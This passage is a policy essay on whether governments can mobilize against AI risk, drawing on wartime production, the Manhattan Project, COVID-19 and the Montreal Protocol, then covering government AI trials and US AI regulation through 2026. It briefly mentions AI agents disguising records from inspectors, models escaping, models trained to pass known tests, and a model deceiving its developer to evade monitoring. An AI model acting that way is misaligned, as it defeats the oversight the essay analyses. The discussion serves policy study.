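After Pearl Harbor the government gave such an order. The last civilian car left the production line on February 10, 1942, and the industry then made about 20 percent of the country's munitions. The new War Production Board could compel any producer to accept war orders. Defense spending rose from under 2 percent of GDP in 1940 to 36 percent in 1944 by Tassava's figures, or over 40 percent according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020). Factories built 921 warplanes in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*. By the spring of 1944 they were building more planes than the armed forces could use, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

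The planning was often poor. Military planners thought an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper in the first two years of war, but it needed nearly a million tons. The government also helped build factories that had no chance of getting raw materials. Gropman says the output was no miracle, because the country had plentiful resources, skilled workers and two oceans to keep bombers away. Those advantages let officials make large mistakes and correct them later. A government responding to powerful AI could do the same only if its early mistakes were survivable.

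### The Manhattan Project's slow start

The warning that Leo Szilard had helped Albert Einstein write reached Roosevelt on October 11, 1939. The next morning, Roosevelt agreed to act. He set up a committee, which made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) describes how university scientists did most of the work for the next year and a half with money from private foundations. Expert reviewers concluded in May 1941 that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and those who conducted a second review in July saw no prospect of immediate applications.

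The government changed its mind that same month because of a British report, which estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would cause an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. American officials had already heard that Germany might build such a weapon, but they had lacked a specific plan from scientists they trusted. On October 9, two months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt told his science adviser Vannevar Bush to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and how much it would cost.

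In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had worked on the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project. Within two days he obtained a site in Tennessee that his predecessor had hesitated to buy. Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on December 28. The project eventually employed over 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service. It cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

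Roosevelt's first meeting about the atomic bomb came more than three years before the project's full approval, and the first test came about two and a half years after that approval. If powerful AI were three years away, a project moving at the same pace would finish almost three years late, but it would finish in time if it skipped the slow start. Governments can do some of that early work, such as commissioning technical plans, before they agree on how serious the danger is.

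Haste also weakened the project's precautions. The physicist Arthur Compton began building the first reactor at a sports ground in Chicago without telling Groves or the supervising committee. When they found out, they took several days to conclude that a runaway reaction in the city was unlikely. Groves skipped the pilot plants that engineers would normally build before full-scale ones.

The project did what Roosevelt asked, but it was a poor response to the danger that had justified it. Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning, though the Allies didn't establish its lack of progress until 1944. American officials had mobilized against a rival that was barely competing, and the weapon they built became a far greater danger than the German program had been.

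### One government, two results in 2020

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus on about January 10, 2020, and researchers in Germany had a working test within days. The United States and South Korea confirmed their first cases at almost the same time. South Korea approved a commercial test on February 4 and had tested more than 100,000 people by early March. The United States, with over six times the population, had tested a few thousand at most.

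The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test and sent kits to public laboratories in early February, but many gave invalid results because of a faulty component. Hospitals and universities could have used their own tests, but once the government declared a public health emergency on January 31, they first needed emergency authorization from the FDA. The FDA didn't relax that requirement until February 29. South Korea faced the same short deadline, so the deadline can't explain this failure.

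The vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, began on May 15, and Americans received the first shots seven months later, on December 14. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programs for Congress. The program supported six vaccines based on several technologies, and companies began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Army engineers oversaw the expansion of factories, and officials gave priority to 18 supply contracts, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The first two vaccines were about 95 percent effective in trials.

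Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, short of the program's goal of 300 million. By then the virus had killed more than 440,000 Americans. Rappler reported that the program went on to invest over $30 billion, and that GAO found the health department unprepared to take over the military's share of the work.

Much of the difference came from how officials organized the two efforts. The CDC's test had a single design, so one faulty component delayed testing across the country, whereas Warp Speed could have succeeded even if several vaccines had failed. Vaccine developers could also build on years of research into related viruses. People could reach opposite conclusions about the same government by looking only at the testing in February or only at the vaccines in December.

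### How countries gave up CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but producers opposed wider limits. In May 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs had caused the loss.

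The treaty initially required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010. They also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made it less attractive to leave the cuts to others. From 1991, a fund of up to $240 million for its first three years helped poorer countries switch.

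DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It could hope to sell the replacements, which cost more, and a ban prevented competitors from undercutting it with the old product. Some replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to cut those.

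Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040, and over Antarctica around 2066. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, which was soon enough because the damage built up slowly. Governments were also able to wait until the harm was visible before acting. Waiting would be much riskier with AI if the first serious failure might be irreversible.

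### Conditions for success

The successful mobilizations met at least some of these conditions: a measurable goal, a known method, funding without the usual checks, a single authority in charge, and few organized groups that stood to lose. An effort to speed up AI would meet them more easily than an effort to make it safe.

| Condition | Past example | Speeding up AI | Making AI safe |
|---|---|---|---|
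| Measurable goal | 300 million vaccine doses | Mostly met: test scores, computing power | Partly met: people can count inspections or break-ins, but not safety itself |
| Known method | Using car factories to make engines | Mostly met: more computing power, better training | Met for ordinary security, not for controlling superhuman systems |
| Money without the usual checks | The blank check from Congress | Mostly met: investors expect profits | Rarely met without an emergency |
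| One authority | Groves | Met within each company | Possible within a country, hard between rivals |
| Few organized losers | CFC producers with substitutes to sell | Mostly met: most losers are unorganized | Not met if safety requires slowing down |

A goal has to be clear enough to act on as well as measurable. In 1940 Roosevelt called for 50,000 airplanes a year, but nobody told his advisory commission what kinds to order. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon landings, each of which had one clear goal, with energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. The energy program had to diversify supplies, protect the environment and develop products companies could sell, and these aims sometimes conflicted. It cost $118 billion over 35 years (in 2008 dollars), more than five times as much as the Manhattan Project, yet people generally regard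 it as less successful.

The Manhattan and Apollo projects also had only one customer, the US government, so neither needed many companies to adopt what it produced, according to research described in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?*. AI safety is more like energy, where companies do have to adopt new technology, because a technique for controlling models protects nobody until developers use it.

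A method doesn't have to be proven at the start. In 1942 nobody knew how to make enough material for a bomb, so the project's leaders pursued four methods at once and later dropped one. If each of four methods has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 76 percent:

1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 0.76

This strategy depends on being able to tell which method has worked. It is obvious when a plant fails to separate uranium, and a vaccine trial shows whether fewer people fall ill. If researchers had four ways to control a superhuman AI and no reliable test for any of them, choosing one at random would still give them only a 30 percent chance of success. Extra money would therefore help much less with controlling such a system than it did with uranium, unless some of it paid for better tests.

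### Building and restraining

Three of the four cases were mainly efforts to build something quickly. Only the Montreal Protocol was mainly meant to restrain a profitable activity, and in that case companies had substitutes within reach. Governments that became alarmed about AI might therefore follow the more common pattern and build more of it.

In November 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a government program to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Such a mobilization could be competent and still increase the danger from AI, so pessimists don't have to believe that governments are incapable of acting.

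The end of car production is a partial exception, since the government had to stop a huge industry from making its main product. According to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942), more than 400 car dealers took their objections to a congressional committee, and the ban was delayed by only 18 days, from January 15 to February 2. The manufacturers had much less to lose than the dealers because they received war contracts. An earlier tax change had also let companies write off the cost of new munitions plants over five years. The ban was temporary, and civilian production returned in October 1945, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*.

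The car ban and the Montreal Protocol suggest that restraint is easier when companies have something else to sell. If a government stopped AI developers from training more powerful models, they could still sell the ones they had. The government could also pay them to find weaknesses in hospital software or to defend power grids. But developers who expect superintelligence to be worth more than everything they sell today would consider this work and these sales poor substitutes. Carmakers in 1942 also knew that no American competitor was still making cars, whereas an American limit on AI would leave Chinese developers free to continue unless China adopted a limit too.

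### What could a mobilization build for safety?

Governments could still use their talent for building on projects that reduce the danger more than they speed up AI. Security is a good candidate. A crash program could build isolated facilities for testing dangerous models and protect the models' weights from theft. Officials could measure progress by hiring skilled attackers and recording how often they broke in or a model escaped. But better security would also protect a company's lead and make it easier to develop AGI in secret, so governments should require companies to give outside evaluators access in return for government help.

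Evaluation could expand quickly too, because it mainly needs trained people, computing power and access to models. The testing failures of 2020 are a reason to fund several independent laboratories and approve their methods in advance, so that one agency's faulty test doesn't leave everyone without a working one. More testing won't make a dangerous model safe, though. Developers can also train models to pass known tests without removing the underlying problem, so some tests would have to stay secret.

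Building verification technology is different because it could make restraint possible. The United States checked Soviet compliance with the missile limits of 1972 using satellites that grew out of a secret program, which had recovered its first film from orbit in August 1960. Verifying limits on AI would require tools that show what a data center is doing without revealing a company's models or a state's military secrets. Engineers might, for example, design tamper-resistant devices that record how many chips took part in a training run. Rival governments would have to trust the devices, so they would probably need to develop or inspect them together, which takes time even with unlimited money.

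Compliance with the ozone treaty is easier to check than compliance with limits on AI training would be, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, while a secret training run leaves no such trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing to enter any factory.

Mobilization is best suited to building defensive stockpiles. Governments could buy protective masks, equipment for cleaning indoor air, and spare parts for power grids, and could pay for vaccine factories that stay ready between pandemics. Companies have little reason to supply these things in advance, because nobody buys most of them until an emergency starts. Warp Speed solved a similar problem by paying for doses before anyone knew which vaccine would work. These supplies would limit the damage if someone used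 AI to make a pathogen or attack a grid, but they would do little against a superintelligence that could find another way to cause harm.

All four programs can start before governments agree on how likely a catastrophe is, and few companies would lose money from them, so they are politically easier than limits on AI development. They would not be enough if Yudkowsky is right that nobody can yet build a powerful AI system safely. Verification would then be the most valuable of the four, because governments could use it to enforce a halt.

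### The mobilizations that never happened

People remember mobilizations because they happened. A list of famous ones says little about how likely a government is to mobilize when it should, and these threats drew much weaker responses:

- Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. Researchers estimate that resistant infections directly caused about 1.27 million deaths in 2019.
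- Climate scientists gave prominent warnings to Congress in 1988, but no large country has reorganized its economy around cutting emissions as the United States did around war.
- In 2004 officials in Louisiana rehearsed for a hurricane that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina did so the next year, with much of the preparation still unfinished.
- President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", but federal energy research peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP, a quarter of the peak share for the Manhattan Project.

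The Manhattan Project owed its success a great deal to American wealth and safety from attack, as well as to good organization. Scientists in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union also worked on fission, but none of these countries built a bomb during the war. As Gosling explains, Germany occupied France, Britain couldn't afford a full program while fighting for survival, Germany never settled on a coherent strategy, and Japan ran short of materials. The Soviet Union succeeded only in 1949.

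As with sleepwalk bias, a fair sample would start with warnings, including every threat that scientific academies or government risk assessors called severe in a given period. Researchers would record whether each government mobilized, how long it took, and whether the response was enough. They would have to judge whether the five conditions were met using documents written before the outcome, since it is easy to decide afterwards that a successful project had a clear goal. The sample would also include failed mobilizations, such as the US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which had government support for large fuel projects but closed in 1986 after oil prices fell.

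Suppose the sample contained 40 serious threats, governments mobilized against eight, and six of those efforts succeeded. Someone who studied only the mobilizations would find a success rate of 75 percent, but governments would have mobilized successfully against only 15 percent of the threats. How well they had done overall would depend on how many of the other 32 threats had needed a mobilization.

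Researchers should also separate threats that called for building something from those that called for restraint. The second group would include leaded gasoline. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, and refiners already knew how to stop engines from knocking without lead, but the United States didn't finish removing lead from gasoline for cars until 1996, some 70 years later. Having a substitute within reach helped make the Montreal Protocol possible, but it wasn't enough to end the use of leaded gasoline quickly.

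## Could capable AI make governments more competent?

In past mobilizations, governments had to find or train people to do the planning. Powerful AI could do much of that work. Anyone who expects such AI soon should therefore also expect governments to have access to far more expertise than they have now, which is a reason for optimism.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe capable AI as giving governments a much larger supply of "cognitive labour". In their example, several AI agents share a policy analyst's job. One reviews licensing rules, another checks case law, and a third contacts outside organizations for data. The system combines their results into a recommendation, which an official approves or rejects.

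AI able to do all of an expert's work would be powerful AI, or close to it, so governments would get the full benefit only once the danger they were preparing for had arrived. Any help before then has to come from weaker systems.

### What officials could use AI for

A ministry could ask a forecasting system how likely it is that AI will be able to break into hospital networks within 18 months, and how much paying for repairs now would help. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that a trusted system with a strong track record could also bring rival governments' expectations closer together. This could prevent races that start because one government underestimates the danger. But a forecasting system builds its track record on questions that are soon resolved, and nobody can check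 its forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe in time to use the result.

AI can already help with drafting laws and policies. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in September 2025 how he had used AI models for that work. He found them very good at listing every legal power the government already had on an issue, but he didn't ask them to propose policies. Ball says models can also supply the standard clauses of a statute, but that a whole statute written by a model from a single instruction will contain mistakes.

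Models could check rules as well as draft them. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, applied to all foreign nationals but cited a rule that covered only certain countries. A routine check might have caught the mismatch before the order went out.

Inspecting developers involves a lot of reading. Suppose a company hands over a million records of what its agents did during tests. An inspector who spent five minutes on each record and worked 1,650 hours a year would need about 50 years to read them all. If a model picked out the most suspicious 1 percent, she would need six months. OpenAI's automated review of its records from the Hugging Face breach suggests that this kind of filtering is realistic. But the model is most likely to miss the records that an agent has disguised well.

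For international agreements, Forethought suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Two governments might jointly examine a model, seal it inside a data center and let it read the operator's records. It would report only whether the operator had exceeded the agreed limit. That would make it easier to prove compliance without revealing secrets. But each government would need to be sure that the other hadn't altered the model or fed it false records. A simpler system could help the staff of the US–China incident channel work out whether an attack came from an escaped agent.

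Officials could also have models search the software of hospitals and power grids for weaknesses and write repairs. Installing the repairs will probably take much longer than finding the weaknesses, because a hospital has to test each repair before installing it on equipment that patients depend on. If a model finds 500 weaknesses in a day and the staff can safely install ten repairs a week, they will need almost a year to finish, and until then an attacker could get in through any weakness that remains.

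### What the British Copilot trials found

Government trials have mostly tested more modest tools. Two British evaluations published in 2025 gave different impressions of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software such as Word, Outlook and Excel.

The UK Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gave licenses to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies from the end of September to the end of December 2024. The 7,115 users who answered a survey reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Seventeen percent noticed no clear saving, and 82 percent didn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

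The Department for Business and Trade was one of those 12 bodies, and it studied its own 1,000 licenses in more detail. It gave about 70 percent of them to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Users kept a diary of how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot, according to *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The analysts counted time as lost if a user had discarded Copilot's output or had done a task only because Copilot was available. The table shows how much this changed the results.

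| Task | Average hours saved, as reported | Average hours saved, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarizing research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Analyzing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The researchers also watched a few people work. Copilot users summarized reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for people without it, and their summaries were more accurate. In Excel, Copilot users were slower, taking 25 minutes compared with 21 for the other group, and less accurate, scoring 1.5 out of 5 compared with 2.7. One group had only six people and the other five, so differences in skill could explain much of these results.

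The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either. But the department had collected little data on productivity because measuring it wasn't a main aim, so the result doesn't show that Copilot didn't raise productivity.

The findings of the two evaluations differ less than their conclusions do, since users in both believed they had saved time. The cross-government survey collected one overall estimate from each person, which researchers can't correct for wasted output. The diaries allowed that correction, but only 32 percent of license holders returned one, and those who did also had to guess how long a task would have taken without Copilot. Enthusiasm among volunteers probably didn't distort the diary results much, because randomly chosen users were about equally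 satisfied.

A third evaluation covers 3,549 office staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, who used Copilot from October 2024 to March 2025. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports an average saving of 19 minutes a day, and 73 percent of staff said the quality of their work had improved.

None of these trials tested whether a government makes better decisions with AI. Staff in legal and policy roles at the Department for Business and Trade found Copilot less suitable for their work because they needed exact wording and a good sense of context. Policy teams in the wider trial had trouble when sources contained conflicting opinions. People in these kinds of roles would write the rules for AI, so the average savings probably overstate what Copilot could have done for AI governance. But all three trials began in 2024, and models have improved a lot since then, so the results are better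 evidence of how officials behave when they get a new tool than of what current AI could do for them.

### How Britain learned to test AI models

The British government has also hired its own technical experts. Its AI Security Institute began testing frontier models in November 2023 and had evaluated more than 30 by December 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that models could complete half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks on average, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. Performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. These tests allowed British officials to follow the trend without relying on companies' announcements.

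According to the government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), the institute has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body in the world, and the team helps companies fix weaknesses before their systems are widely used. The government is describing its own institute, but such early access would shorten the delay that secrecy causes, at least for the models that companies agree to share.

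The AI Security Institute has also tested whether particular safeguards work. In October 2026 it published a study of open biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. Removing the material worked, but further training could undo the protection. In another test, researchers asked coding agents to recreate biological AI tools from limited published information. If the agents can do this, a government gains less by restricting access to the original tools.

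Britain has thus become much better at noticing and understanding dangers in about three years, mainly by hiring people, without waiting for powerful AI. Those people can also judge whether an AI tool is good enough for other officials to use. It is harder to say how often their findings have changed a decision, because until late 2025 the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Testing a model also doesn't give the government legal power to stop its release.

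### Why governments may struggle to use the tools

Governments are often slow to adopt new technology. Ball gives the example of US agencies that have cut staff but can't spend the unused wages on AI, because AI comes out of a fixed IT budget and they aren't allowed to move the money. Freedom of information laws create another problem, since an official's conversation with a chatbot may become a public record. According to Ball, young staffers get around this by using personal accounts, so their agencies can't check how they use AI or protect what they type into it.

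But adoption can be fast. In the Government Digital Service trial, the share of license holders who actively used Copilot rose to 83 percent during the first month. The departments already used Microsoft's software, which made adopting Copilot much easier than buying an inspection system from a new supplier would be.

Governments would also depend on the companies they regulate. If inspectors use OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI, the company could make the model less likely to flag problems at OpenAI, and it has a reason to do so. Even an honest supplier may have to withdraw its product. After the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, organizations lost access to Mythos 5 even if they were using it to defend computer systems. A foreign ministry that had built its defenses around either model would have lost them overnight because of another government's order.

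Inspectors could reduce this dependence by comparing several companies' models and running some models on government computers. Using different models also protects against shared mistakes. Bullock and colleagues warn that one AI system used by many agencies could make harmful decisions at scale, much as a single faulty component held up COVID-19 testing across the United States.

Officials may also receive advice they can't check. In the diary study, 22 percent of respondents said they had noticed Copilot present false information as fact, 43 percent said they hadn't, and the rest didn't know, didn't answer or hadn't used it. The people who noticed nothing may have had accurate answers, or they may have missed the errors. Some users admitted they didn't check every output. Careful checking can also cancel the benefit, because an official who reads a whole report to verify its summary saves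 no time.

This problem will get worse when AI gives advice that no official could have worked out alone. The model can write out its reasoning for auditors to follow, but as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge, researchers don't yet know how faithfully such explanations reflect what the model is doing. Officials can rely less on these explanations if they ask for work that is easier to check than to produce. For example, a lawyer can look up each legal power on a list in an afternoon, even if compiling the list would have taken her weeks.

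Governments sometimes fail to act on good advice. Bullock and colleagues describe a field study in which a model identified fraudulent companies for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist. The department was still slow and inconsistent in following up, because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings.

Even a well-organized government saves less time than the speed of its AI tools would suggest. Suppose officials spend six months researching and drafting a rule and 18 months on consultation, bargaining and votes. If AI makes the research and drafting ten times as fast, the rule still takes 18.6 months, down from 24.

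Lobbyists, companies and rival states can use the same tools. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 pages of comments a week and has just enough staff to read them. If AI lets it handle 5,000 pages but lobbyists use AI to send 10,000, the agency falls behind despite reading five times as much. Bullock and colleagues expect a similar contest over what governments can see, in which officials use AI to monitor financial activity and others use it to make that activity harder to follow.

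Tools for verifying agreements are less vulnerable to this problem, because each government benefits when its rival can also check compliance. Governments should therefore prioritize them over tools that mainly help one side win an argument.

### Why adoption has to come before the danger

Forethought argues that small changes in timing could matter a great deal if they bring a protective capability into use before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. A government must already be using the protective capability by then, and governments can adopt a tool long after it is invented.

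Suppose an inspection tool becomes possible when AI reaches a quarter of the capability at which it becomes dangerous, and a government needs 12 months to buy the tool, test it and train staff. If capability doubles every seven months, the danger arrives 14 months after the tool becomes possible, which leaves two months to spare. If it doubles every four months, the danger arrives after eight months and the government is four months late:

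2 × 7 − 12 = 2 and 2 × 4 − 12 = −4

Faster progress makes both the tool and the danger arrive sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time governments need for training and procurement. So someone who expects very rapid progress should expect better tools but be less confident that governments will have them in time. A government that cut its adoption time to six months by preparing in advance would be ready in both cases.

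Evaluation adds to the delay. Markson's article on the Department for Work and Pensions trial appeared 16 months after the trial began. In that time, a capability that doubles every seven months grows about fivefold, and one that doubles every four months grows 16-fold. A department that waits for a full evaluation before adopting each tool will always be using old technology, but without any testing it may rely on bad advice. Shorter trials on tasks with known answers would reduce both the delay and the risk of bad advice.

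In some fields, the same AI capability is both useful and dangerous. A model that can find weaknesses in software helps attackers as soon as it helps defenders, so much depends on who uses it first. Criminals can start sooner because they don't need procurement approval, as government agencies do. Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but the advantage lasts only until attackers get a comparable model.

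Forethought thinks that extra effort could speed up the development of some tools by many months or even years, especially those that companies have little commercial reason to build. Tools for verifying treaties are probably among them, since they have very few possible customers. A government or charity could start now by collecting training examples, designing tests of accuracy and persuading the officials who would use the system. One government can do most of this without anyone else's agreement, whereas slowing down a dangerous technology often requires a consensus.

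### More capable governments can still govern badly

Bullock writes in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI* that governments that adopt AI too slowly may let criminals outpace them, while those that adopt it too quickly and without safeguards may end up using it for surveillance. A tool that helps an inspector search a company's records could also help a security service search for critics of the government. AI can therefore greatly increase state capacity without making a government more likely to choose good measures.

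Bullock and colleagues draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong. A state that is too weak can't keep order or protect anyone's rights, while nobody can restrain one that is too strong. AI could push a country out of the corridor by strengthening the government's control over its citizens or by giving private groups more power than the government can handle.

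*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to estimate how the power of state and society changed in 12 countries. In the United States, both grew strong together. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 moved towards state domination, while in the Democratic Republic of the Congo both remained weak. The results closely match Acemoglu and Robinson's account, but this isn't independent confirmation if the models learned that account from their training data.

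Even accurate enforcement can be oppressive. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall driving software that rolled through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty intersections. The law forbids this, but police officers can ignore harmless cases. Software makes every violation visible, and Bullock and colleagues worry that AI could also expose every violation of many laws that are tolerable only because officials don't always enforce them.

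In other cases, greater capacity could make enforcement fairer. The US tax agency frequently audits people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because their returns are simple enough to process automatically. Black single mothers have borne much of the burden. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could assess people's circumstances better and examine the complicated returns of the rich. The agency's leaders would still have to decide to use it that way.

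AI could also weaken the pressures that make governments treat people well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states have historically needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and argues that this dependence may do more than elections to keep governments responsive. A government that gets most of its revenue and labor from AI would have less reason to do what its citizens want. It would also need fewer officials, who can refuse an unlawful order or leak it to a newspaper.

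Ball hopes that AI will take over most technical administration and leave political decisions to a much smaller government, perhaps more like that of the early United States, which had about 1,000 federal employees. That might be efficient, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled those few posts. Forethought likewise warns that some coordination tools could help small groups gain and keep power. One safeguard is to give legislatures, courts and auditors their own AI tools and access to the records of the systems that ministries use, so that they can still investigate a government that works much faster.

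## How have governments and developers responded since 2023?

Barnett and Schubert expected people to react more strongly as AI became more dangerous, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expected the reaction to achieve very little. The record since 2023 can test these expectations, as long as we don't treat a worried speech and an enforceable law as the same kind of response. It helps to sort responses into four grades:

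- Attention: speeches, hearings, summits and public concern.
- Voluntary commitments: promises that a company or government can drop without a penalty.
- Binding rules: duties that an agency or court can enforce.
- Sufficient measures: steps strong enough for the risk as the people warning about it describe it.

People disagree about what response would be enough. Someone who thinks good testing can keep AI safe might accept a strict testing law, but Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop advancing general AI.

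### From Biden's order to California's SB 53

In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that independent experts would help test their models before release. President Biden's executive order that October required developers to give the government their safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. Days later, at the Bletchley summit in Britain, 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

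President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. Trump didn't need a vote in Congress to remove the duty because Congress had never made it law.

California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers to keep a way to shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to take reasonable care to prevent such models from causing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring,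 if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 53 is binding, but it sets no minimum safety standard. A pessimist can say that California passed it only after dropping the duties that would have restricted developers most. An optimist can reply that the state passed it within a year of the veto of an earlier bill, even though some of the affected companies had fought that bill.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

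New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois followed with SB 315. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought a federal draft bill drew on all three states' laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Companies may also find it easier to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere than to run a different safety program in each state.

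Colorado weakened its rules instead. Its 2024 AI Act, which covered automated decisions in areas like hiring and loans, drew lawsuits from the US Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with one based mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

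Technology companies want Congress to override, or preempt, state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

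The Senate vote is hard to explain if the industry simply gets what it wants from Congress. But senators needed much less agreement to reject a moratorium than they would need to write a federal law, because those who wanted strict rules could vote with those who only wanted to protect states' powers.

### Washington in 2026

After the summer's incidents, Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote in a September post that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves and didn't need the government to tell them to slow down. Several Republican senators said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch the day after Trump's post, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

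Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, but leaves open the possibility of regulation. Companies had made Biden a similar promise of outside testing three years earlier.

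Trump also pointed out that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". It was using some of that power. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had also been binding. But neither action created a standing requirement to test frontier models, because an inquiry enforces existing duties and the order covered two models for less than three weeks.

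Members of Congress had proposed such a requirement. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors to check compliance every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model would help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

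The draft would also have imposed a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI. Hendrix reports that the Democrats who lead their party's House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor. In Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte called this "a frustratingly slow process" but still hoped for a floor vote in December.

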